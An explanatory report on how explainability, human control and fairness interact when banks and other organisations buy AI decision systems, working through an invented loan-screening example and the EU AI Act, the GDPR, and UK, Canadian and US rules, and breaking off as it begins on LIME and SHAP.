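# Explainability, human control and fairness as joint requirements when organisations buy and use AI

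## What do explainability, human control and fairness ask of an organisation?

Banks, employers and public agencies use AI systems to make or prepare decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, whom an employer interviews and whose benefit claim an official checks twice. An AI system here is software that infers a score, ranking or recommendation from data about a person. Organisations that act on these outputs face three requirements. Explainability means that the organisation can explain accurately and understandably why the system produced a particular output. Human control means that a person can actually change, refuse or stop what the system does. Fairness means that the system, and the staff who act on its outputs, do not put one group at an unjustified disadvantage to another.

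Policy documents have listed explainability, human control and fairness together for years. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, cover explanation, human oversight and fairness under separate headings. In daily work, though, the requirements depend on each other, and a buyer who specifies them one at a time can end up with a system that passes every check but leaves staff unable to correct a wrong decision.

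Two organisations usually share the work. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses it in its own work. Both terms come from the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and are defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. In a purchase, the provider is the supplier and the deployer is the buyer, but a bank that builds its own scoring model is both. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, advises in its *Policies and procedures* that an organisation using a bought system is still responsible for the decisions the system makes, and must satisfy itself that the supplier has done its part.

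### A bank with 10,000 applications

In an invented example, a public bank buys a system to screen 10,000 loan applications a year. Group A submits 6,000 of them and has a base rate of 80%, meaning that 80% of its applicants would repay. Group B submits 4,000 and has a base rate of 60%. In both groups, the system approves 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
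|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Would repay | 4,800 | 2,400 | 7,200 |
| Would not repay | 1,200 | 1,600 | 2,800 |
| Approved | 4,560 | 2,480 | 7,040 |
| Approved, but would not repay | 240 | 320 | 560 |
| Declined | 1,440 | 1,520 | 2,960 |
| Declined, but would repay | 480 | 240 | 720 |

The table presents the bottom row as known, but a real bank could only estimate it, because it does not find out whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

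The AI Act defines an AI system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A buyer needs something easier to measure, and can mostly rely on four quantities: accuracy, harm from errors, speed and expense. Accuracy is the share of correct outputs, here 8,720 out of 10,000, or 87.2%. The harm from errors depends on the type of error and who bears it. The bank loses money on the 560 bad loans, while most of the harm from the 720 wrong refusals falls on the people refused. If a bad loan costs the bank five times as much as losing a customer through a wrong refusal, the 560 bad loans cost it as much as 2,800 wrong refusals, and it might reasonably prefer a system that makes more errors overall but approves fewer bad loans. Speed is the time from application to decision. Expense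 includes the licence and the hours that staff spend checking, explaining and correcting outputs.

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, adds that measures of accuracy should take into account how people and the system work together. The 87.2% is the accuracy of the software alone. Applicants get the result after a caseworker has dealt with the software's output, and the accuracy of those results can be higher or lower.

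### Explainability, and for whom

*Managing explanations* (2025), a paper for financial regulators by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, defines explainability as the extent to which a person can get an explanation of a model's output. Organisations sometimes confuse this with publishing documents. A bank could publish its source code, its data sources and a long technical report and still be unable to explain a particular refusal to the applicant. In NIST's terms, transparency covers what happened in the system, explainability covers how the system reached a decision, and interpretability covers why it reached that decision and what the output means to the user. NIST also warns that a transparent system can still be inaccurate or unfair, though outsiders find these faults harder to detect in an opaque one.

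An Austrian operator refused a customer a phone contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that handing over an algorithm does not in itself explain such a decision, but that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. Drawing on earlier work, Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) hold in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* that a useful explanation must be not only intelligible but also faithful, meaning that it accurately describes the model's behaviour. An applicant given a clear and plausible but false reason would be worse informed than if they had been given no reason at all.

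The ICO's guidance, *What goes into an explanation?*, distinguishes process-based explanations, which show that the organisation designed and ran the system responsibly, from outcome-based explanations, which give the reasons for one decision. Published documentation can supply much of the process-based kind but little of the outcome-based kind. How much of each a person needs depends on what they have to do next.

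The applicant has to decide whether to contest the refusal or change something and apply again. The most useful explanation for that decision is a short statement that the bank recorded an income of €1,400 a month and would have approved the loan at €1,900. Some applicants will also want to know whether the system discriminates against people like them. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) attributes this expectation to affected people. Answering them requires figures for whole groups, because an explanation of a single case cannot settle the question.

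The caseworker must judge whether to rely on the output before the decision takes effect. She needs to see which data the system used, which data counted most, and how uncertain the result is. She also has to explain the reasons to the applicant in ordinary language, so she needs an account she can follow herself. An auditor looks mainly for patterns across all 10,000 decisions and for records that prove what the bank did, including how it tested the system and what it changed afterwards. The manager wants to know whether the system helps staff to decide and saves money. According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), managers and engineers also use explanations to trace unexpected behaviour and to justify outputs to customers.

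The same person can belong to more than one of these audiences. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) describes interviews in which people took up the viewpoints of other roles and wanted explanations of both the whole system and single cases, preferably linked. For example, a caseworker who sees a third odd refusal in a week needs to know, as an auditor would, whether the refusals form a pattern, and a tool that can only show one case at a time will not help her.

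An explanation can itself be unfair. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) uses the term epistemic fairness for the equal ability of all groups to understand explanations and act on them. If the bank's refusal letters make sense only to fluent readers with some financial training, other applicants can't use the explanation even though they receive the same one.

### Human control, and what a person in the process adds

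Many organisations meet the demand for human control by putting a person between the system and the decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that this alone does not ensure better outcomes. Wagner, in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls it "quasi-automation" when people serve as a rubber stamp in an otherwise fully automatic process.

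The EDPS describes how Poland's public employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers had formal authority to override the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above.

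One reason such arrangements fail is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. Article 14 of the AI Act requires overseers to remain aware of it. The ICO also describes the opposite fault, in which staff distrust the system and ignore correct outputs. But psychology is only part of the problem. In the Polish case, training the advisers to be more sceptical would have achieved little, because their manager had forbidden them to act on their doubts.

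Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two roles a person can have in a system by their causal effect on its decisions. A "gate" must approve each case before a decision comes out, while a "switch" watches and can block or alter decisions that come out by default. If the person at a bank went home early, refusal letters would wait in a queue under the first arrangement but still go out under the second. The two roles are usually called human in the loop and human on the loop, and the difference is easy to miss on a sliding scale of automation. Baum and Laux point to a well-known scale on which a computer that acts only after approval sits one step below a computer that allows a limited time for a veto, even though a person's silence stops the first from acting and lets the second go ahead.

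The timing of a human review also affects whom it can help. Someone who reviews the day's refusals before the letters go out can still correct the decision for an individual applicant, while an audit a week later can only improve how future applicants are treated.

A manager who can withdraw the system has another form of control, which the 2019 guidelines call human-in-command. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* describes it as high-level supervision with the power to decide when and how to use the system. Gaube, Langer and colleagues' *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives a hospital example in which the different forms of control work together. A radiologist overrides one wrong output, a governance committee restricts the tool to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead suspends its use. In the bank, the equivalents would be a caseworker, a credit committee and the head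 of lending.

Each form of human control has drawbacks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates case-by-case approval as the strongest form but also the slowest, and as prone to become rubber-stamping when volume is high. If the bank spent ten minutes on each of 10,000 applications, the work would take nearly 1,700 hours, roughly one employee's working year. Watching for exceptions preserves speed but relies on people staying alert, which they struggle to do over time. Reviewing totals works at any volume but detects harm to individuals late. People may also do oversight work poorly or reluctantly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave subject experts 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers. Many checked the answers one by one and found that approach ineffective and frustrating.

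Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared watcher can protect people better than an approver who merely clicks, and they reserve the term "human oversight" for the corrective role. Their conclusion about watchers is persuasive, but their definition is too narrow for a buyer. The bank may have to fill all of these posts at once, so it is more useful to apply the term to the whole arrangement of people, information, authority and tools through which control works. Their caution about combining posts still applies. A caseworker who approves loans all day is poorly placed to judge a process she is part of, so someone independent should review the overall pattern of decisions.

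### Fairness and overall accuracy

A system can have high overall accuracy and still treat groups very unequally. If the bank's totals stayed at 560 bad approvals and 720 wrong refusals, but every wrong refusal fell on group B, accuracy would still be 87.2%, and a supplier could report the same figure for both versions of the system. Yet the second version would refuse 720 of the 2,400 people in group B who would repay, or 30%, and none of those in group A.

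In the version the bank bought, good borrowers have the same 90% chance of approval in either group. The system still approves 76% of group A and 62% of group B, because the share of good borrowers (the base rate) differs between the groups. Whether that gap is unfair depends on which measure of fairness the bank uses, and the common measures conflict when base rates differ. The bank therefore has to choose one and explain why.

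Fairness also covers more than the model's outputs. The ICO looks for it in the data, the design, the outcomes and the way staff use the system. NIST notes that a system whose predictions are fairly balanced across groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. For example, a blind applicant who could not complete an online loan form would not appear in the table above, because they would not be among the 10,000.

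### One declined application

Suppose the system declines a self-employed applicant from group B because the bank's data feed missed his second account and recorded an income of €1,400 a month instead of €2,300. If the caseworker sees only the word "decline" and a score, she can accept the result, overrule it on a hunch, or assess the application from the beginning, which uses up the time the system was supposed to save. If the screen also identifies income as the deciding factor, she can compare the recorded figure with his bank statements and correct the error in minutes. The applicant can also send in the missing statement if the bank tells him what income it recorded, but he has nothing to appeal against if he knows only that his score was too low.

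Showing people the reasons for an AI recommendation does not guarantee that they will correct its mistakes. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described to them. Their choices became significantly less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easily read explanation. The caseworker needs an explanation that helps her spot mistakes, because one that merely reassures her may make them harder to spot.

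She can also introduce unfairness that the system did not have. Suppose reviewers recheck all 2,960 refusals and overturn only wrong ones. They approve half of the wrongly refused applicants in group A (240 people) but only a quarter of those in group B (60 people), perhaps because group A's paperwork looks more familiar to them. Accuracy rises from 87.2% to 90.2%, but good borrowers now have a 95% chance of approval in group A and 92.5% in group B, whereas the system alone gave both groups the same chance. The bank would find this gap only if it recorded overrides by group and compared them, because no single file would show it.

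Experiments suggest that the worry is realistic. In one by the European Commission's research centre, which the EDPS also reports, 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with advice from an AI system designed to reduce bias and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Information about bias may help. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that 48 participants working on parole cases decided more fairly when a visual display showed them the AI's bias. The display did not significantly reduce automation bias, and it made the software harder to use. With so few participants this is early evidence, but it is consistent with the arithmetic of the loan example. The reason for one refusal and the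 pattern across groups are different information, and a reviewer may need both.

### From need to withdrawal

The requirements apply from the moment the bank first considers a system. At this stage, the bank describes the decision it wants help with, the people affected and the errors it can tolerate. The University of York's guidance on human control counts the decision whether to deploy a technology as a form of control, alongside the power to override it in operation. The ICO likewise wants explainability assessed before work on a system begins.

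Next, at the purchase stage, the bank turns its needs into a tender, a contract and an acceptance test, which the delivered system must pass before the bank takes it over. Much of what staff can do later depends on this stage. If the contract does not give the bank access to the reasons behind individual outputs, the caseworker in the example will not have them when she needs them.

While the system is in use, the bank monitors results by group, records overrides, answers appeals and checks whether the applicants or the software have changed since the test. The bank may later withdraw the system because the contract ends, a better system appears, or the head of lending decides that the current one does too much harm. The head of lending can in practice make that decision only if the bank still has people who can assess applications without the system, or if applicants can wait while the bank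 finds some.

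## What does the law require, and from when?

In December 2026, a bank in the EU that uses AI to screen loan applications must already comply with data protection law, discrimination law and new consumer credit rules. The AI Act's detailed duties for such systems start on 2 December 2027. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them days before that date.

Those duties apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives credit scoring and CV sorting as examples. Annex I lists product safety laws, and AI can be high-risk when it serves as a safety component of a product they cover, such as a medical device or a lift. A supplier can argue that its Annex III system poses no significant risk, for instance because the system only sorts paperwork, but it must document its reasoning and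 register the system. This exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, so the bank's loan screener is high-risk regardless of the supplier's assessment.

### What the provider must build

Most of the technical duties fall on the provider. The law firm Osborne Clarke sets out the current wording of these duties in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Article 10 requires the data used to train, validate and test a model to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also take account of the setting in which the deployer will use the system, so data on borrowers in one country may be a poor basis for lending in another. The provider has to look for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. The article doesn't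 specify a fairness measure or a permitted gap, so it doesn't settle whether the supplier of the bank's system should narrow the difference between approval rates of 76% for group A and 62% for group B.

Under Article 13, the system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, what could reduce that accuracy, how people can oversee it and, where relevant, how to collect and read its logs. The bank will care most about two further items: the system's results for particular groups, which the provider must give "when appropriate", and its ability to supply information that explains an output, which the provider must describe "where applicable". A supplier whose product has no explanation function might therefore reply that it has nothing to describe. The general duty to make outputs interpretable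 would still apply, but the bank could end up arguing over what it requires.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and the provider must declare the level and the metric in the instructions. The Act sets no minimum, so an accuracy of 87.2% alone doesn't determine whether the bank's system complies. The article also requires providers to address feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale. Such a loop could easily arise in a loan model that learns only from the people it approved.

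Human oversight has its own provision, Article 14. The provider must deliver the system in such a way that the people who oversee it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly with the tools available;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
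- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

The article requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively" but gives no test of effectiveness. It doesn't specify how many wrong outputs an overseer should catch, how much time she needs for each case, or whether she must see a refusal before the letter goes out. A bank could claim to comply whether it had one overseer or ten for 10,000 applications. On automation bias, the article requires only awareness, and an overseer who is aware of the bias can still give in to it. The only number it sets is for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. A draft European standard on oversight is meant to supply some of the missing detail.

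### What the deployer must do

Article 26 governs daily use. The bank must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Polish employment offices whose managers forbade overrides would have failed this requirement for lack of authority alone. Where the bank controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is being used to help decide their case, and an employer must tell its workers before it uses such a system on them.

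A related duty, in Article 4, became weaker in July 2026. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure, as best they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. It now requires them to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, and states that they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. From December 2027 the bank will not be able to use the weaker duty to excuse an untrained overseer, because Article 26 sets a stricter requirement for that post.

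Under Article 27, some deployers must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The bank is therefore covered even if it is not a public body, and it must notify the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act, of the results. Since the amendment, the bank may refer to its data protection impact assessment where the two assessments overlap.

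Article 86 entitles the applicant to ask the deployer, here the bank, for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that are based on the output of most Annex III systems, have legal or similarly significant effects, and that the applicant believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The applicant does not have to show that a machine decided alone. The bank must answer, although the supplier holds much of the information it needs to do so.

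Under Article 25, a deployer can also become a provider. A bank does so if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses a general-purpose tool to score borrowers. It then takes on all the provider's duties. The original supplier must help by providing documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. A bank that plans to build loan screening on a general language model should first check whether the supplier has made such a statement.

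### The amended dates

The postponement comes from the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Published accounts give different adoption dates because several institutions acted in turn. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) records Parliament's vote on 16 June 2026 as 423 in favour and 57 against, with 174 abstentions. The Council approved the regulation on 29 June. It was signed on 8 July, the date it carries in the Official Journal, which published it on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July.

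The regulation postpones the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and the duties in Articles 8 to 27. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

If a high-risk system was on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to its provider and deployer only once its design changes significantly. According to the recitals of Regulation 2026/1744, this exemption applies by type and model. A supplier that lawfully sold one copy in November 2027 could therefore go on selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements, and a bank that signs a contract in 2028 might receive a system that the duties do not cover. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. Whether a state-owned bank counts as a public authority depends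 on its legal status, which the bank in the example should settle before it relies on either rule.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 is outside the postponed sections and has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that make a system high-risk are postponed, and the exemption for older systems covers nearly the whole Act. On a literal reading, the right therefore applies to no system before December 2027, though a court might prefer a reading that gives it some effect. The bank would do well to answer requests for explanations now, especially since other laws already oblige it to explain many of the same decisions.

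### Sensitive data for bias tests

To find out whether a system disadvantages an ethnic or religious group, someone has to know which applicants belong to it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts the use of such data, along with data on health, sexual orientation and a few other matters. These restrictions don't cover sex or age, so the bank can compare results for men and women under the ordinary rules.

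The original AI Act made an exception allowing providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data when they needed it to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this exception to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation, record why it needed the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The article allows deployers to use sensitive data in this way but does not require them to test for bias.

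One condition, that other parties may not receive or access the sensitive data, will cause trouble when organisations buy AI. If the bank records applicants' ethnic origin for a bias test, it apparently cannot give those records to the supplier who would have to repair the model. The bank would have to run the comparison itself and pass on only the totals.

### Unfinished standards, unchanged duties

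A harmonised standard is a technical standard written by the European standards bodies at the Commission's request. Once it is listed in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The lack of such standards was one of the official reasons for the delay. In July 2026 the law firm COBALT described both the standards and the Commission's guidelines as still in development. In September, legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) reported that CEN and CENELEC, the bodies responsible, were still working on the standards. The draft on quality management, prEN 18286, had been the first to reach public consultation, in October 2025. A tender that asks only for "compliance with the AI Act" therefore refers suppliers to the legal text alone, which repeatedly uses the open-ended word "appropriate".

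Raposo objects that the delay moves the dates but leaves the faults in the rules. She argues that standards meant to cover health care, policing and education may be workable in one field and nearly meaningless in another, and that too few assessment bodies are qualified to check products under several laws at once. Providers who could not comply because there was no standard may still lack one at the new deadline. Among industry lawyers, Noerr (2026) also complained that the reform gives businesses too little relief, while Freshfields warned clients not to slow down, because the obligations have not changed.

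Raposo's point about standards applies fully to the bank. The shortage of assessment bodies matters less, because a credit-scoring supplier checks its own compliance. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones may need an outside assessor. The sixteen-month delay could still help if good standards arrive in that time. Even then, the bank would have to decide for itself how many cases its overseers can handle and which gap between groups it will accept.

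### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is a refused online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

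Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, token human involvement does not take a decision outside the article. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result, and has to consider the relevant data.

The Court of Justice widened the article's reach in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a poor score for her. When she asked how the agency had calculated the score, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weightings secret, and argued that it only informed banks, which made the decisions. The German court found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly"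 on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the agency would have owed no explanation, and the bank would not have had the information to give one.

The judgment concerned a score from an outside agency, but it should worry any organisation whose staff rarely disagree with the software. Suppose the bank's caseworkers review all 2,960 refusals and overturn 15, about 0.5%. The bank would struggle to show that people were making these decisions. The Court gave no percentage, and a low override rate could also mean that the system is usually right, so the bank needs evidence of what its reviewers examined as well as how many decisions they changed.

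The second case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), concerned the refused phone contract and what a person can demand to know about an automated decision. In February 2025 the Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally excluded access where it would endanger a business secret. A supplier can therefore still argue for confidentiality, but neither it nor the bank can decide the matter. The bank must be able to produce the information for the authority, which it cannot do if the supplier has never shared it.

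As of December 2026, Article 22 has not been amended. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a rewrite that would, among other changes, let an automated decision count as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made it. An early draft from the member states dropped the changes to the article, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. In October the member states settled their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks can begin once Parliament also has a position, White writes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The German news site netzpolitik.org expects Parliament's position in February, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

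From 20 November 2026, the bank also has duties for consumer loans under Directive (EU) 2023/2225 on consumer credit. A consumer whose credit assessment involves automated processing can ask for a clear explanation, give their own view and have a person review the decision. These rights apply even if the processing is only partly automated, so the bank cannot avoid them by adding a caseworker. National laws put the rights into effect, and the details can differ by country.

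EU discrimination law applies whether or not an organisation uses AI. Directives from 2000 and 2004 forbid discrimination on grounds of race, ethnic origin and sex in access to services, including loans. They also forbid neutral-looking rules that put one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can justify the rule as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. If groups A and B were ethnic groups, the bank might already have to justify the gap between 76% and 62%, a year before Article 10 of the AI Act applies.

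### The United Kingdom and Canada

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. An organisation may now make significant decisions solely by automated means on most of the usual legal grounds, if it tells people about the decision and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. Stricter rules still apply to decisions based on sensitive data. A British bank could automate all 10,000 loan decisions without relying on one of the EU's three exceptions, but it would still need staff who can reopen a case.

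Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments but not private lenders. It specifies when a person must decide, which Article 14 of the AI Act leaves open. A department completes a published questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels according to its possible effects. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two upper levels. This requirement does not guarantee that the person will examine the case. Departments must also test for unintended bias and give people a meaningful explanation.

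### The United States

The US has no general federal law on AI decisions. Federal agencies follow two memoranda that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. M-25-21 covers the use of AI. For "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that are a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, it requires testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, trained operators, human oversight and a way to appeal. M-25-22 covers purchases and directs agencies to guard against dependence on one supplier and to secure their rights over data. The memoranda do not bind private companies, and an administration can replace them without a vote in Congress.

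Lenders have a much older duty. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a creditor that refuses an application to give the specific principal reasons, or to tell the applicant that they can request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. However, under the official commentary, the creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Under this rule, the self-employed man whose income the bank recorded as €1,400 instead of €2,300 might be told only that his income was insufficient. He could easily accept that reason, whereas seeing the recorded figure would have exposed the mistake.

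Colorado was the first state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI, SB 24-205 of 2024, which would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Legislators delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 they appear to have replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which focuses on notices, reasons and human review and starts on 1 January 2027. Because the start date has changed before, a lender with customers in the state should confirm it in the published statutes.

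New York City has the longest experience with mandatory bias audits. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates. They must have had the tool independently audited within the past year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. In the loan example, that would be 62% divided by 76%, or about 0.82. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

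In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The missing reports do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does so. An outsider therefore cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

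Enforcement has not cleared this up. The New York State Comptroller's audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), found that the responsible city agency had received only two complaints in two years, though candidates can hardly complain about a tool they don't know exists. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The evidence is from one city and one type of decision, but it counts against any rule that lets an organisation decide privately whether it is covered.

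### Who owes what to whom

| Who | To whom | What | Legal basis | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer | Instructions with accuracy and limits; interpretable outputs; a system people can oversee | AI Act, Articles 13–15 | From 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (products) |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Authorities, on request | Proof of suitable data and of measures against bias | AI Act, Articles 10, 11 and 16 | Same dates |
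| Deployer of an Annex III system | Affected people | Notice that the system is in use; competent overseers with authority | AI Act, Article 26 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Public bodies, credit scorers, life and health insurers | Market surveillance authority | Results of the fundamental rights impact assessment | AI Act, Article 27 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Deployer of an Annex III system | Affected person, on request | Explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | AI Act, Article 86 | Formally since 2 August 2026; effect doubtful before December 2027 |
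| Organisation that decides by automated means, including some credit agencies | Affected person | Human intervention, a chance to contest, and an account of the logic applied | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | In force |
| EU consumer lender | Applicant, on request | Explanation and human review of an automated credit assessment | Directive (EU) 2023/2225 | Applies from 20 November 2026, through national law |
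| UK organisation that decides by automated means | Affected person | Information, a chance to comment and contest, human intervention | UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | In force |
| Canadian federal department | Affected person and the public | Published impact assessment, explanation, and a human final decision at the upper two levels | Directive on Automated Decision-Making | In force |
| US lender | Refused applicant | Specific principal reasons, directly or on request | Regulation B | In force |
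| New York City employer with a covered tool | Candidates and the public | Notice and a summary of a yearly bias audit | Local Law 144 | In force, weakly enforced |

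## What kinds of explanation can a system give?

An applicant refused by a bank often has a legal right to reasons, but the law mostly doesn't specify what form they must take. The bank can use an interpretable model, whose workings a person can read directly, or get a post-hoc explanation by applying a separate method to the output of a black-box model. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes local explanations, which cover one output, from global explanations, which describe how the model behaves overall.

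### Models that a person can read

A points score is the simplest interpretable model. Developers typically fit a statistical model to past loans and round its weights to whole points. Suppose the bank approves anyone with at least 65 points and is scoring the self-employed applicant whose monthly income it wrongly recorded as €1,400.

| Input | Points available | His record | His points |
|---|---|---|---|
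| Monthly income | 10 below €1,900, otherwise 25 | €1,400 | 10 |
| Missed payments in two years | 30 for none, 15 for one, 0 for more | None | 30 |
| Time with the bank | 5 under two years, otherwise 15 | One year | 5 |
| Other debts | 20 for none, 10 for some | Some | 10 |
| Total | | | 55 |

The table is both the model and its explanation, so the two cannot differ. A caseworker can redo the sum by hand, and an auditor can challenge any row. But the table is crude: an applicant with an income of €1,899 gets 15 fewer points than one with €1,900, and a missed payment loses the same number of points whatever the applicant earns. A rule can also be easy to read and still be bad. Points for time with the bank put recent immigrants at a disadvantage, and a reader has to know something about the applicants to notice this.

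A short decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. The first might be whether the applicant has missed a payment, the second whether he earns at least €1,900, and the third whether he has been a customer for two years. The applicant's path through the questions is the reason for the result. Software builds the tree by choosing, at each step, the question that best separates past borrowers who repaid from those who did not. A slightly different set of past loans can therefore produce a different first question and change everything below it. Trees also quickly become unreadable as they grow, because five levels of questions lead to at most 32 end points but ten can lead to 1,024.

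An additive model replaces the coarse steps of a points score with one curve per input. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, give the general form:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_D(x_D)

Here β₀ is a starting value, each x is an input such as income, and each f is the curve that turns that input into a contribution. The income curve might rise steeply up to €2,000 and then flatten. A caseworker reads one value off each curve and adds them up, and an auditor can inspect the whole curve, which is the same for every applicant. A plain additive model misses combinations, such as a large loan that is risky only for someone on a low income. Developers can add a term for a pair of inputs, but the reader then has to interpret a surface instead of a curve.

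The curves describe the model exactly, but they can mislead people about what affects the outcome in the real world. When two inputs move together, as income and rent often do, the model can attribute their effect to either. Zhang and colleagues showed this with artificial data in which they knew that three inputs directly affected the outcome. When they replaced one of the three with an input that closely tracked it, the typical prediction error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539. A bank choosing between two such models would see almost no difference in performance, yet one would omit a real cause and show a convincing curve for its replacement. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving experts several models that perform almost equally well to compare, instead of a single one.

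### LIME and Shapley values

If the bank has bought a black box, its supplier will probably offer explanations from LIME or SHAP, two widely used post-hoc methods. Both run the model on altered versions of a case and record how the output changes, so neither requires access to the model's internals.

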